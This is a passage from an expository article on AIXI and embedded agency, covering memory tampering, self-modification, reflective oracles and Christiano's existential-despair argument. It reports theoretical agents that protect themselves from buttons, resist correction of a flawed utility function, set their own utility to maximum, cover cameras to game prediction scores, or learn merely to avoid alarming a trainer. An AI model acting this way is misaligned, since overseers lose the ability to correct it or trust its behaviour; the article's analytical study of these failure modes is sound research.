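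Christiano then raised a problem of timing. Suppose someone presses the button at time 100, and this changes AIXI's memory of time 10. AIXI now seems to remember something odd happening at time 10 and a person pressing a button much later. It cannot learn that the press caused the oddity, because none of its environment programs lets a later event affect an earlier percept. A percept at time 10 cannot depend on what AIXI did at time 50, for example, although the button press can. Christiano allowed one exception, a program in which the whole history is fixed in advance and revealed step by step. But an AIXI that believed such a program would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

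Armstrong answered by looking for a common cause. If people were already planning at time 10 to press the button, AIXI could learn that people in a certain frame of mind cause both the oddity and the later button press. It might also notice that nothing odd happens during long periods without human contact, and keep away from people. This works if the plan already exists at time 10 and AIXI can detect signs of it, but someone who decides on a whim at time 95 leaves no such signs. Armstrong's conclusion about altered memories therefore covers only clumsy changes that people plan well ahead.

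Even when a reward maximizer such as AIXI makes a correct inference, tampering with its memory can still mislead it. AIXI uses past rewards only as evidence about future ones. If someone changes its memory of the reward at time 10 from 0 to 1, AIXI may try to recreate the circumstances of time 10. It will receive 0 again and learn that those circumstances don't produce reward. But if the tamperer then changes that memory too, the circumstances will look rewarding again, and AIXI may keep returning to them.

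*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) treats this subject formally by making the agent's memory part of the environment, which can therefore change it. The paper shows that in some environments only an agent that acts randomly can be optimal. To illustrate, suppose an agent must turn left at one junction and right at the next, the junctions look alike, and the environment wipes the agent's memory in between. A deterministic agent makes the same turn twice and always fails, while an agent that flips a coin at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time. AIXI has no reason to flip coins, because it assumes that it will remember the first junction.

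### Teaching self-protection through the reward

One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that AIXI would do much better with a good teacher and a safe place to learn. Other readers heavily downvoted the comment, though Wyeth defended it years later, saying it was true as far as it went. Armstrong took up the idea in 2014 in *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*, where a human controls the reward. The human lowers the reward whenever something dangerous comes near the machine, and raises it when AIXI leaves a repair robot intact or improves it. AIXI might then learn to defend and repair itself without ever representing itself.

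Armstrong thought the method might extend to other weaknesses. AIXI cannot win a game that requires it to limit its own computation, but a trainer could reward it for building a simpler agent to play on its behalf. If a button cut AIXI's calculations short, the trainer could reward it for pressing the button at the right times. He admitted that the trainer might need to be impossibly intelligent. His main point was that unqualified statements about what AIXI would or wouldn't do are often wrong, because AIXI can behave as if it knew something that it cannot represent.

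A trainer who knew about the reversal button could protect it by taking away reward whenever AIXI let anyone near the button. AIXI would then have a reason to cover the button, although it still couldn't predict what the button does. As with anvils, the weakness of this training is that AIXI may learn only to avoid alarming the trainer. One reader suggested that AIXI might then remove the trainer's fear and experiment with nuclear weapons. Armstrong called this a "very valid point".

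Another reader described training as a roundabout way to change the prior. If $P$ is the original prior over histories and $s_0$ is the history of the training, the trained agent gives a later history $s$ the probability

$$P'(s) = P(s_0 s \mid s_0).$$

The reader argued that if the trainer only wants a different prior, it would usually be better to choose that prior and build it in directly. Under the formula, training only reweights the hypotheses AIXI already has, and adds none in which the machine's condition affects AIXI's later choices.

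### Putting the agent's code in the environment

Adding such hypotheses requires changing the definition of the agent. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) studied agents modeled on AIXI that can rewrite their own code, in environments that can read the code but not change it. Such an agent can be mortal, meaning that it can turn itself into a program that no longer pursues its utility function.

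They tested their agents with the Simpleton Gambit. AlexMennen's wiki entry, *Simpleton Gambit*, describes it as an offer of extremely high reward to an agent if it modifies itself so that it can only ever take some default action. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per cycle with ten cycles left, and is offered a reward of 1 in every cycle. If the offer is genuine, accepting is the right choice, because it brings 10 instead of 6. Suppose also that the agent earns nothing after accepting a false offer. An agent that foresees this accepts only if it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine. AIXI would accept at any probability above zero, because it would assume that after a false offer it could go on earning 0.6 per cycle.

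Ring and Orseau's companion paper from the same year, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, lets the environment rewrite the agent's code as well. One of their agents receives utility only while its original code is intact. They put it in an environment that does nothing to it after action 1 but deletes its program for one step after action 0. They argue that once the agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it will never try action 0 again. This is Armstrong's power button with an agent that loses utility when it is off, so the agent protects itself. But it also stops exploring, so it would never find out if action 0 later became harmless or even useful.

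Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, took this further in two steps. In the first, the agent proposes its next policy in each cycle, and the environment decides which policy it actually gets. Such an agent can in principle predict that people will alter its memory or give it better code, which AIXI, AIXItl and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine cannot do even in principle. But an outside computer of unlimited power still runs the code. In the second step the environment does the computing too, and the value of a history becomes

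$$V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_{t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_1\ldots\pi_{t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t) + V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability that the world will produce that state after the earlier ones. The utility function $u$ scores the result, and $\gamma_t$ weights that step. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no $\max$ inside it, because physics determines everything the agent does after it starts. The only choice is the initial program $\pi_1$, which must fit within a set length. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value.

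In the example of the reversal button, $\rho$ includes the even chance that someone will press it and turn the agent into a destroyer of Grues. The formula gives a value of 9 to a program that covers the button and 5.5 to one that ignores it, so it selects the program that covers it. Orseau and Ring's own example is a pattern of cells in the Game of Life, a simulated world in which small moving patterns called gliders can destroy whatever they hit. The agent receives utility as long as a part they call its heart survives, so the best initial program is the one that best avoids gliders.

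To find that program, the designers would have to know $\rho$, a good description of the universe they live in. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it. They also avoid the question of how an agent should reason about itself, because they score each program from outside and let the best one handle self-reasoning in whatever way works. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares tried to answer that question with a similar model, in which agents approve a change to their own code only if they can find a suitable proof about it. If an agent's reasoning about its successors is too powerful, that reasoning becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes. If it is too weak, the agent has to reject obviously good ones.

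### When an agent would choose to change itself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which agents would press such buttons themselves. In their model every action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use in the next step. An agent that wants to stay as it is chooses its present one again. They compare three ways of calculating the value of an action:

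| Agent | Judges future events by | Expects later actions to come from | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | its present policy (its future one would give the same result) | seeks it |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present utility function | its future policy | avoids harmful changes |

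Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent enters the command because its future self will then rate every position as perfect. They prove that this is an optimal policy for such an agent. A realistic agent expects that its future self would stop trying to win. It judges that outcome by its present utility function, so it keeps playing chess.

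An ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent, as long as its beliefs, utility function and available policies take no account of past modifications. It may therefore damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues remark that agents built on a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant, and AIXI is such an agent. Their theorem generalizes Armstrong's conclusion about the reversal button but covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. They refer readers to Orseau and Ring for changes made by the environment.

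Hibbard had reached a similar result for realistic agents in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent changes itself only if the change strictly increases its value. Everitt and colleagues point out that with this rule his result also holds for ignorant agents, since they are indifferent to changing themselves and the rule allows a change only when it brings a gain. They drop the rule and let the agent break ties in any way. If its first policy is optimal by the realistic calculation, every later policy it adopts will act just as well by the original utility function in every situation the agent actually reaches. Those policies might still act badly in situations that never arise.

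The proof assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do, but AIXI cannot learn this about the reversal button. Even when the approach succeeds, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken utility function. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, because exploring usually lowers the utility it expects.

### Recalculating past actions

Wyeth's modified AIXI is meant to learn what tampering does while staying much closer to Hutter's definition. That definition specifies what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but not after a history containing an action it would never have chosen. The obvious extension has AIXI update on whatever actions were taken and continue from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a dumb friend play a video game badly and then being handed the controller. The friend's mistakes are not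 evidence about the rules of the game. If electrodes in its hardware make AIXI choose badly, it will treat those choices the same way, as Armstrong's agent did after someone pressed the reversal button.

Wyeth's alternative disregards the actions that were actually taken. It keeps the remembered percepts and works out afresh what AIXI would have done at each step:

$$\hat a_t = \pi(\hat a_1 e_1 \ldots \hat a_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

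Here $\pi$ is AIXI's policy with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and $\hat a_t$ is the recalculated action. The agent then chooses its next action as if it had taken the recalculated actions all along.

Armstrong's button shows the difference. Suppose someone presses it without warning in cycles 3 and 5, for one cycle each time, and AIXI can see afterwards that it was pressed.

| Cycle | Button | Bit the machine sent | Recalculated bit | Grues |
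|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 1 | 1 | one more |
| 2 | up | 1 | 1 | one more |
| 3 | down | 0 | 1 | one fewer |
| 4 | up | 1 | 1 | one more |
| 5 | down | 0 | 1 | one fewer |
| 6 | up | 1 | 1 | one more |

If AIXI goes by the bits the machine sent, those bits account for every change in the number of Grues, and the button's position adds no further explanation. If it goes by the recalculated bits, the same output had opposite effects depending on the button's position. An environment program in which the button reverses AIXI's outputs then fits the evidence, so AIXI has a reason to cover the button. If it could see a press coming, it could also send a 0 to get a Grue.

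Wyeth proved that this works for any computable corruption of the agent's actions. Let $c(a_i \mid h_i, \hat a_i)$ be the probability that the machine carries out $a_i$ when AIXI intends $\hat a_i$, where $h_i$ is the history of real actions and percepts before step $i$, and let $\mu$ be the true environment. The probability that the corrupted machine receives the percepts $e_1 \ldots e_t$ is

$$\sum_{a_1\ldots a_t}\;\prod_{i=1}^{t} c(a_i \mid h_i, \hat a_i)\,\mu(e_i \mid h_i a_i).$$

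This is also the probability that an uncorrupted AIXI would receive those percepts in a larger environment that first corrupts its actions and then passes them on to $\mu$. The two probabilities are equal because the recalculated actions depend only on percepts, so the corruption can affect the agent's reasoning only through them. If $\mu$ and $c$ are computable, so is the larger environment. It is therefore already among AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI can learn the tampering as it would any other rule of its environment.

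Wyeth's answer to the anvil problem builds on this. Before giving AIXI powerful motors, engineers would let it study the outside world and tamper with its hardware in ways that do no lasting harm. AIXI would find that its actions are corrupted in ways that follow the laws of physics, and could infer that crushing the hardware might corrupt them permanently. It would then avoid anvils without believing that its choices depend on a computer.

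The theorem concerns corrupted actions. AIXI needs accurate memories of its percepts to recalculate those actions, so the theorem does not cover Armstrong's other two memory buttons. If someone suppressed AIXI's memory for a while and then restored it, AIXI could discover that its actions in between were not the ones it would have taken, and come to see such episodes as harmful. If someone erased the memory permanently, AIXI would still have nothing to compare.

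Wyeth leaves some problems of an AIXI inside its own world unsolved. His argument about the anvil is well supported only for a very good approximation of AIXI. A weaker one might regard its own past mistakes as corrupted actions and learn that more computing power prevents them, but he could not prove this, because the approximation may not improve steadily. A commenter added that an agent may find it much harder to foresee the effects of becoming smarter than those of being damaged, and Wyeth agreed that this was an open question. He also suspects that even his modified AIXI can learn about its hardware only from disturbances to its own performance, and could not work out that it is part of the universe merely by observing that the universe contains computers.

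## Why AIXI cannot represent itself

Wyeth's suspicion that AIXI could not discover it is part of the universe goes back to the LessWrong debates. Critics there gave three reasons why AIXI cannot represent the machine it runs on:

- AIXI is uncomputable and its hypotheses are all programs, so none of them can contain AIXI.
- AIXItl is computable, but it takes far too long to run for the programs it considers to simulate it.
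- No hypothesis can state that a certain machine in the world computes the agent's own actions.

People often confused two problems: AIXI is not in its own hypothesis space, and it has no way to link its actions to the machine that computes them. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a March 2014 dialogue, the LessWrong writer Rob Bensinger argued that neither AIXI nor AIXItl is in its own hypothesis space. He concluded that two identical agents of this kind could never fully understand each other, or learn about their own computations from their twin's. The conclusion about their own computations depends on the missing link between machine and actions, which would be missing even if the agent were small and easy to compute.

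### No program contains AIXI

A short proof by contradiction shows that no program can calculate AIXI's predictions. Consider only worlds that ignore the agent's actions and send it one bit per cycle. Suppose some program could calculate the probability that the universal prior gives to each possible next bit after any string of bits. One could then write a second program, the contrarian, that runs the first in every cycle and prints whichever bit is less likely (0 if they are equally likely).

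Every bit the contrarian prints had a probability of at most 1/2, so the universal prior gives its first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. But the contrarian is itself an environment program. If it is $c$ bits long, it has a weight of $2^{-c}$, and that weight counts toward the probability of everything it prints. Therefore

$$2^{-c} \;\leq\; \text{probability of the contrarian's first } n \text{ bits} \;\leq\; 2^{-n}.$$

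This is false whenever $n$ is larger than $c$. A 500-bit contrarian program produces the contradiction at its 501st output bit, so no program can calculate the predictions.

The same trick does not work directly on AIXI's actions. Suppose an environment computes which lever AIXI will pull and rewards only the other one. AIXI would never receive a reward, but the simpler hypothesis that neither lever is ever rewarded would fit all its experience, so there is no contradiction. Leike and Hutter's bounds on the exact agent, which are harder to prove, do cover its actions.

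Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as harder to compute than the environments it considers. This remains true when its hypotheses are probabilistic. One such hypothesis feeds coin flips to the universal machine, so it prints each string with exactly the probability the universal prior assigns it. But no hypothesis can calculate the universal prior's predictions and act on them, as an AIXI in the world would.

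### Dai's uncomputable worlds

Wei Dai thought that ruling out uncomputable worlds was a problem in itself. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), he asked how a reasoner using Solomonoff induction would respond to an alien with a device that no program can imitate, such as a halting oracle, which correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. After many tests, a person might start to believe that the device is a halting oracle. Solomonoff induction gives that explanation a probability of zero, so no amount of testing can raise it.

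Dai argued that a richer set of hypotheses would have a similar problem. Suppose the set includes everything that can be described in some more powerful formal language. Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently strong formal language can define truth for its own sentences. The language therefore cannot describe a device that correctly labels each of its sentences true or false, so a reasoner using this set would also give that device zero probability.

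His other argument adapts Berry's paradox. For any probability distribution $P$ and some tiny number, let $x$ be the first object whose probability under $P$ is below that number. This description of $x$ fits on one line, so a prior that favours simple things should give $x$ a reasonable probability, but $P$ by definition gives it a tiny one. A commenter objected that the description doesn't count because nobody can compute $x$ from it. Dai replied that we can't be sure physics rules out a device that finds $x$ and outputs it.

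He also asked whether Solomonoff induction might be good enough in practice, even with the wrong beliefs. It predicts a halting oracle's answers surprisingly well. Suppose someone numbers all programs and asks the oracle, in order, whether each of the first million halts. A program can reproduce every answer if it contains the number one million and the number of those programs that halt. It runs the million programs in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. Each number takes about 20 bits, so with 300 bits of instructions the program is about 340 bits long.

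Solomonoff's method therefore gives the million correct answers a joint probability of at least $2^{-340}$. Whenever it favours the wrong answer, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so this can happen at most 340 times. The reasoner never believes that the oracle exists, but it predicts nearly all of the oracle's answers. It can do worse with other uncomputable devices, because some produce bits that no program can compress. It would also do worse if someone asked the oracle only the questions that the reasoner gets wrong.

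### AIXItl is too slow to simulate itself

The diagonal proof does not apply to AIXItl, which is an ordinary program. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), MIRI researcher Nate Soares gave a different argument about an agent with limited resources. He imagined a predictor that considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. If there are a thousand such programs and each may run for a thousand steps, the predictor may need a million steps per turn. A program that models a world containing the predictor needs at least as many, but none of the programs considered runs for more than a thousand. The predictor therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence.

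Soares named AIXItl as an example of such a predictor, but Hutter's limits apply to the candidate programs that choose actions, not to the worlds those programs model. AIXItl therefore doesn't rule out a world with an AIXItl in it. But no candidate has time to simulate such a world step by step, because AIXItl runs up to $2^l$ candidates in every cycle.

The difficulty is the time self-simulation takes, not the length of the program. AIXItl's code is short, consisting of a search procedure and three limits. A program can also contain a complete description of itself, as a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* pointed out, citing quines, which are programs that print their own source code. But a program that runs a copy of itself to find out what it will do next never gets an answer, because the copy has to run another copy, and so on.

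### The mirror

Even an agent with none of these difficulties could not identify itself using AIXI's formula, which tests each environment program only on the percepts it outputs. If a program simulates every transistor of a machine in the world, and that machine produces exactly the actions AIXI takes, the match does not increase the program's weight.

Suppose one hypothesis describes only the levers, and another, ten bits longer, also describes the machine that pulls them. If both predict the same percepts, the longer one will always have 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight. If the agent also had to predict its own actions, and the shorter hypothesis treated each pull as a coin flip, each pull the longer one predicted correctly would double its relative weight. The two would have equal weight after ten such pulls, and after twenty the longer one would have 1,024 times the weight of the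 shorter.

Commenters on Soares (2014), *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, argued about how much of itself AIXI could represent. One imagined an AIXI that already understands physics and has a mirror nearby. The commenter said it would make something up about the part of the machine that does the uncomputable induction, because it can't describe that part correctly. But the commenter saw no reason why it couldn't learn about its camera and motors, which obey computable physics. Soares agreed about the camera. He added that AIXItl might even notice that the contents of its memory chips match its calculations, but it still wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting the code.

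The commenter then traced the signals through an imagined simulation and found the gap that Dai had described. The voltage at the machine's outputs comes from the action AIXI is considering, not from the simulated processor. After rereading Hutter, the commenter wondered whether AIXI discards futures in which the considered action differs from what the simulated machine would do, but the formula contains no such check.

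### Two identical agents meet

A reader called matheist doubted Bensinger's claim about twins. He suggested letting two such agents study themselves in mirrors, with a smiley face that lights up whenever they receive a reward, and then putting them in a room together. He thought each should recognize something like itself.

Two identical AIXI agents can at least predict each other in a simple case. Suppose each agent's only observation is which of two actions its twin has just taken. The agents start out the same and receive the same percepts, so they always act alike, and each agent's observation matches its own action. A program that takes the agent's action as input and outputs it unchanged is among the shortest possible. It predicts the twin perfectly, even though no program could compute an exact AIXI's actions without that input.

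AIXI might even cooperate with its twin. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Under the copying hypothesis, AIXI gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Under a hypothesis in which the twin's move does not depend on AIXI's, defecting always brings 1 more. If AIXI considers only a single round, it cooperates when it gives the copying hypothesis a probability above 1/2. The probability will get that high only if the twins have tried both actions, since a history of constant defection fits an opponent that always defects as well as it fits one that copies AIXI.

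But this hypothesis treats the twin as a kind of mirror and does not describe what computes AIXI's own actions. Another reader pointed out that if an anvil crushes the twin, the survivor's percepts continue. Matheist then proposed connecting several AIXItls so that each could read the others' percepts. If someone crushed one, the rest would receive garbage from it and might expect the same to happen to themselves. Like what AIXI could learn from the cameras of crushed robots, this inference covers percepts but not the processor.

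A third reader imagined one AIXI with machines in different cities, all sharing their data. AIXI could learn that it can no longer see or act in a city once someone destroys its machine there. This is probably the most favourable case for AIXI, because it survives to learn from the loss. It could then protect its remaining machines for the reward they bring in, but it would have learned nothing about damage to the cables that connect them.

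### Partial self-models

Defenders of AIXI often replied that no agent has a complete model of itself. Most people survive without knowing how their own brains work. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) also accepts that a self-model correct in every detail would have to be as big as the agent.

There is a good reply to the objection that AIXI is uncomputable. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that always does the opposite of what the predictor expects, so every such predictor has some simple sequence that it always gets wrong. AIXI's hypotheses include arbitrarily close computable approximations of AIXI, but not AIXI itself. AIXI therefore loses its guarantee of learning, since the usual theorems assume that the true world is among the hypotheses. MIRI calls this the problem of realizability, or of having a "grain of truth".

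A rough self-description also weakens the objection about running time. Someone who knows only that thinking happens in the brain can predict the effect of a crushed skull without simulating any neurons. An agent can likewise describe its hardware roughly and treat the rest as chance. Soares also wanted a theory of how to reason about worlds too large to compute. This is part of what researchers call logical uncertainty, and in 2015 he thought no satisfactory theory of it existed.

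The reply fails to address the missing link between AIXI's processor and its choices, because human self-models, though crude, do connect people's brains to their choices. People expect to stop choosing if their brains stop working. AIXI could have a perfect model of its processor and still have no hypothesis in which the processor makes its choices, so adding detail to the model does not help.

This does not settle how AIXI would behave, because if the connecting code depends on the processor, AIXI could still have a reason to protect the processor. In the discussion of his post, Bensinger accepted that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually formed a concept of death, but he still wanted hypotheses about the world without the agent. The commenter Cyan answered that AIXI's programs can already simulate such a world, since only their predictions have to concern the agent's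 inputs. Cyan is right, but nothing in the simulation marks which machine's absence would matter to AIXI's choices.

### Naturalized induction

Bensinger used the term "naturalized induction" for the general problem of how a reasoner that is part of the physical world should learn about that world. The wiki entry *Naturalized Induction* lists the five posts he wrote on the subject between December 2013 and March 2014, beginning with *Building Phenomenological Bridges* and ending with *The Problem with AIXI*.

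For Bensinger, a bridge is a rule that connects physical events with experiences, for example by specifying which charges on a camera chip the reasoner will experience as blue. AIXI's connecting code does something similar, but only for inputs and outputs. Bensinger wanted a reasoner that could treat its own thinking as a physical process and change its mind about which physical process that is. Three AIXI researchers commented on a draft of the last post. One found it more thoughtful than most criticism of AIXI, but thought it read like a raw transcript of a conversation.

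In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Soares tried to replace the argument with a game that AIXItl is certain to lose. The game is set in Botworld, a simulated grid where each robot's computer is part of the world and other robots can inspect it. A robot called Rob has cargo worth $1, and another called Omega has cargo worth $100. Omega will give up its cargo only if the first eight memory registers of Rob's computer show that Rob is committed to dropping his own. A short program written for this game can set the registers correctly. An AIXItl running on Rob can write only to the output register, so it can never pass the inspection, however large it is or however long it trains.

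One commenter proposed getting around this by running AIXItl inside a virtual machine and making each of its actions a whole program for Rob's computer. The computer would save a backup of AIXItl, run the program and then restore the backup. Soares thought something like this could probably work, but that it was a backwards way to study self-modification. The workaround weakens his example, because AIXItl could win without learning that it runs on Rob. The game mainly shows what happens when the designers give AIXItl too few outputs.

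Another of his games, Heating Up, does not have this weakness. In the 2015 version, an agent can take one prize from a box, for a reward of 1, or break a code and take all ten. Breaking the code requires a lot of computation, and if a thermometer on the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys the prizes. Two agents can therefore choose the same action and receive different rewards because one used more computation than the other.

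Hutter's framework cannot express this, since an environment program receives only the action. A reader suggested giving the agent heat sensors so it could learn which actions go with high temperatures. Soares, writing on LessWrong as So8res (2015), answered that some agents might learn the game this way, but AIXItl almost certainly couldn't because it has no way to compute less for a few steps.

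Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, made naturalized induction one of the technical problems on MIRI's research agenda. They asked which environments embed a given agent, what a simplicity prior over those environments would be, and how to score the agent. Soares's 2015 paper develops these questions by comparison with Solomonoff's problem, where all three have answers. A predictor $A$ there receives the score

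$$SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\sum_{t}\log A_t(M_t).$$

$M$ is a program that prints bits, $\langle M\rangle$ is its length, and $A_t(M_t)$ is the probability $A$ gave to the bit $M$ printed at turn $t$. A probability of 0.8 for the printed bit scores about −0.22, 0.5 scores about −0.69, and 1 scores 0.

Each part of this formula causes problems for a predictor inside its world. The sum should include only worlds that contain the predictor, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The set of worlds should also include the real one, even if present-day physics is wrong, and it is unclear how to measure simplicity over such a set.

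Scoring a predictor by its accuracy can reward the wrong behavior when the predictor is embedded in the environment it predicts. It could cover its own camera, correctly predict darkness from then on, and earn a nearly perfect score. Soares asks whether a predictor should score better for building new sensors or for making its surroundings easier to predict. He calls for a way to score embedded predictors but offers no formula.

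*Naturalized Induction* on the Alignment Forum lists formalizing or generalizing the anvil problem as one part of the project. The objection had thus become a request for a definition, and one could agree that a definition was needed without agreeing that AIXI would destroy itself.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The most successful mathematical approach so far starts from the contrarian, a program that does the opposite of what is predicted of it. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described reflective oracles, which can answer whether a program with access to the same oracle will print 1 with a probability above 1/2. If a contrarian queries the oracle about itself, any definite answer will be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2. If it answers yes half the time, the contrarian prints 1 half the time,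 and there is no contradiction.

MIRI researchers used these oracles to define a reflective AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle. The agent is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so its hypotheses can include worlds containing equally powerful agents. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so an algorithm can approximate reflective AIXI better the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. They think its main weakness is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear what the theory implies about agents that improve themselves.

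Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its own later actions and looks only one step ahead for an improvement. The theory assumes that an optimal policy is among those the agent considers. Wyeth and Hutter say that their 2025 paper with Leike and Taylor proves that reflective oracles can provide suitable beliefs.

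Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent. If its policy takes 100 bits to describe and the world contains another machine that runs the same policy, Self-AIXI's prior counts those 100 bits twice, once for the agent and once for the world. The agent therefore learns nothing about itself from seeing how the other machine works, as Bensinger had said of AIXI and its twin.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, remove this separation. Their agents consider whole universes, each a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Such a program can describe the 100-bit policy once and use it in two places by adding a few more bits. If it adds ten, the universe with two copies takes 110 bits for the policies instead of 200, which makes it $2^{90}$ times as likely. Meulemans and colleagues prove that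 under a prior of this kind, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the agent can treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice and cooperate.

A universe program comes close to the hypothesis that AIXI lacks, because it can use the same code for a machine in the room and for the agent's own actions. It gains weight whenever it predicts those actions correctly. Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses, even when that universe contains other agents of the same kind. But their theory still starts from a history already divided into actions and percepts, so it does not answer Soares's question of how to find an agent in a world made only of physics.

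Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a different approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in 2021. The AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) presents it as a way to make progress on naturalized induction. Wyeth and Hutter consider it a more extreme departure from Hutter's framework than their own attempt, joint AIXI, which simply applies the universal prior to actions and percepts together.

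## Existential despair: an agent that concludes its actions do nothing

Most critics expected a physical AIXI to overlook the machine it runs on, but in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, posted on LessWrong on 8 December 2011, Paul Christiano argued that it was more likely to notice the machine. He thought an approximate AIXI would learn enough physics to explain its own outputs, begin to doubt that its decisions affect anything, and then behave erratically. He considered this a worse failure than self-destruction.

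### The box and its two wires

Christiano's agent, A, is a physical computer running an approximation of AIXI. It sits in an indestructible box, so the anvil problem does not arise. It receives inputs through wire W1 and sends outputs through wire W2. A can work out the laws of its universe, and those laws and the initial conditions together have a short description. Given that description, another 10,000 bits are enough to specify what travels along the two wires.

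Christiano first pretends that A can do perfect Solomonoff induction, weighing every program exactly. He considers two programs:

- Model 1 simulates the universe, puts A's outputs onto W2, and returns whatever arrives on W1. It is essentially Dai's program E, physics plus connecting code.
- Model 2 simulates the universe, including A's computer, and returns whatever arrives on W1. It ignores A's outputs, as Freeman's hypothesis did.

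Both programs predict every input correctly, because the simulated computer in Model 2 sends the same bits down W2 as the real one. Model 2 is shorter because it doesn't have to find W2 in the simulated universe and take control of it. Christiano estimated the difference at around 10,000 bits and thought the true figure was probably higher. A difference of 10,000 bits gives Model 2 $2^{10{,}000}$ times the weight of Model 1.

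When Christiano repeated in the comments that both models are perfect predictors, one commenter objected that they contradict each other. The commenter thought A could easily find out which was right by sending signals down W2, since Model 1 would be correct if the wire was intact and Model 2 if someone had cut it. But if A sends a 1 as a test, Model 2 has already simulated A's computer sending that 1. The models differ only about what would have happened if A had sent something else. No experience can show which model is right about that, but AIXI's formula chooses actions by comparing exactly those alternatives.

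### How odd hypotheses take over

Model 2 gives every action the same expected reward, so it has no effect on A's choice, as Dai had told Freeman. If these were the only two models, A would act as if Model 1 were true, however improbable it was. Christiano added that many other programs lie between Model 1 and Model 2 in length. His deliberately silly example, Model 3, works like Model 2 except that if A ever outputs the string 0011011000111010100, its next input includes a large reward.

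For example, suppose Model 1 is ten bits longer than Model 2, and Model 3 is three bits longer than Model 2. Model 2 then has 1,024 times as much weight as Model 1, and Model 3 has 128 times as much. A has one cycle left and can send either a useful command or the odd string.

| Model | Relative weight | Reward for the useful command | Reward for the odd string | Weighted gain from the odd string |
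|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 128 | 1/2 | 1 | +64 |

With only Models 1 and 2, A would send the useful command, even though it gives Model 1 a probability of less than 1/1,000. Adding Model 3 reverses the decision. The imbalance is far greater in Christiano's set-up, where Model 3 has $2^{9{,}900}$ times the weight of Model 1 if the exception in Model 3 takes 100 bits to state.

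A sends the odd string, receives no jackpot and rules out Model 3. It then moves on to Model 4, which predicts a reward for a different string. A program of this kind is shorter than Model 1 even if its target string is 9,800 bits long, so A would not run out of strings to try. Christiano did not expect A to do exactly this, since other odd programs would affect its behaviour in more complicated ways.

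Poor results would not correct A. Its real reward falls while it sends odd strings instead of useful commands, but Model 2 simulates a computer that sends odd strings and predicts the same fall, so the fall is not evidence for Model 1 over Model 2. A also does not weigh the harm its experiments do, because that harm counts against the experiments only in programs like Model 1, where A's outputs reach the wire.

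The argument works only if specifying the connection to W2 takes more bits than an arbitrary exception like Model 3's. A commenter asked how many bits it would take, given that every model must locate W1 anyway and W2 leads out of the same box. Christiano agreed that finding W2 would take considerably fewer bits once a program had found W1, but thought the number would still be large enough. A program also has to specify when to set the voltage on W2 and to what. If all this took 200 bits and Model 3's exception took 100, Model 3 would have $2^{100}$ times the weight of Model 1. If the W2 details took only 50, Model 1 would have $2^{50}$ times the weight of Model 3, and A would behave sensibly unless some shorter exception existed. Christiano gave no way of estimating either number. His case rests on the fact that an exception about rewards can alter A's inputs directly, whereas Model 1 has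 to change the right object in a simulated universe at the right time.

Another commenter suggested a better-behaved program that would work out, without altering physics, what must logically follow if A's algorithm gives a certain output. An agent that relied on this program would decide roughly as updateless decision theory recommends, as if choosing what its algorithm does everywhere it runs. The commenter thought a trainer might bring this about by rewarding the right decisions. Christiano conceded that training might make A behave like such an agent, but doubted that it could ever make A believe the program.

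### Could an approximation escape?

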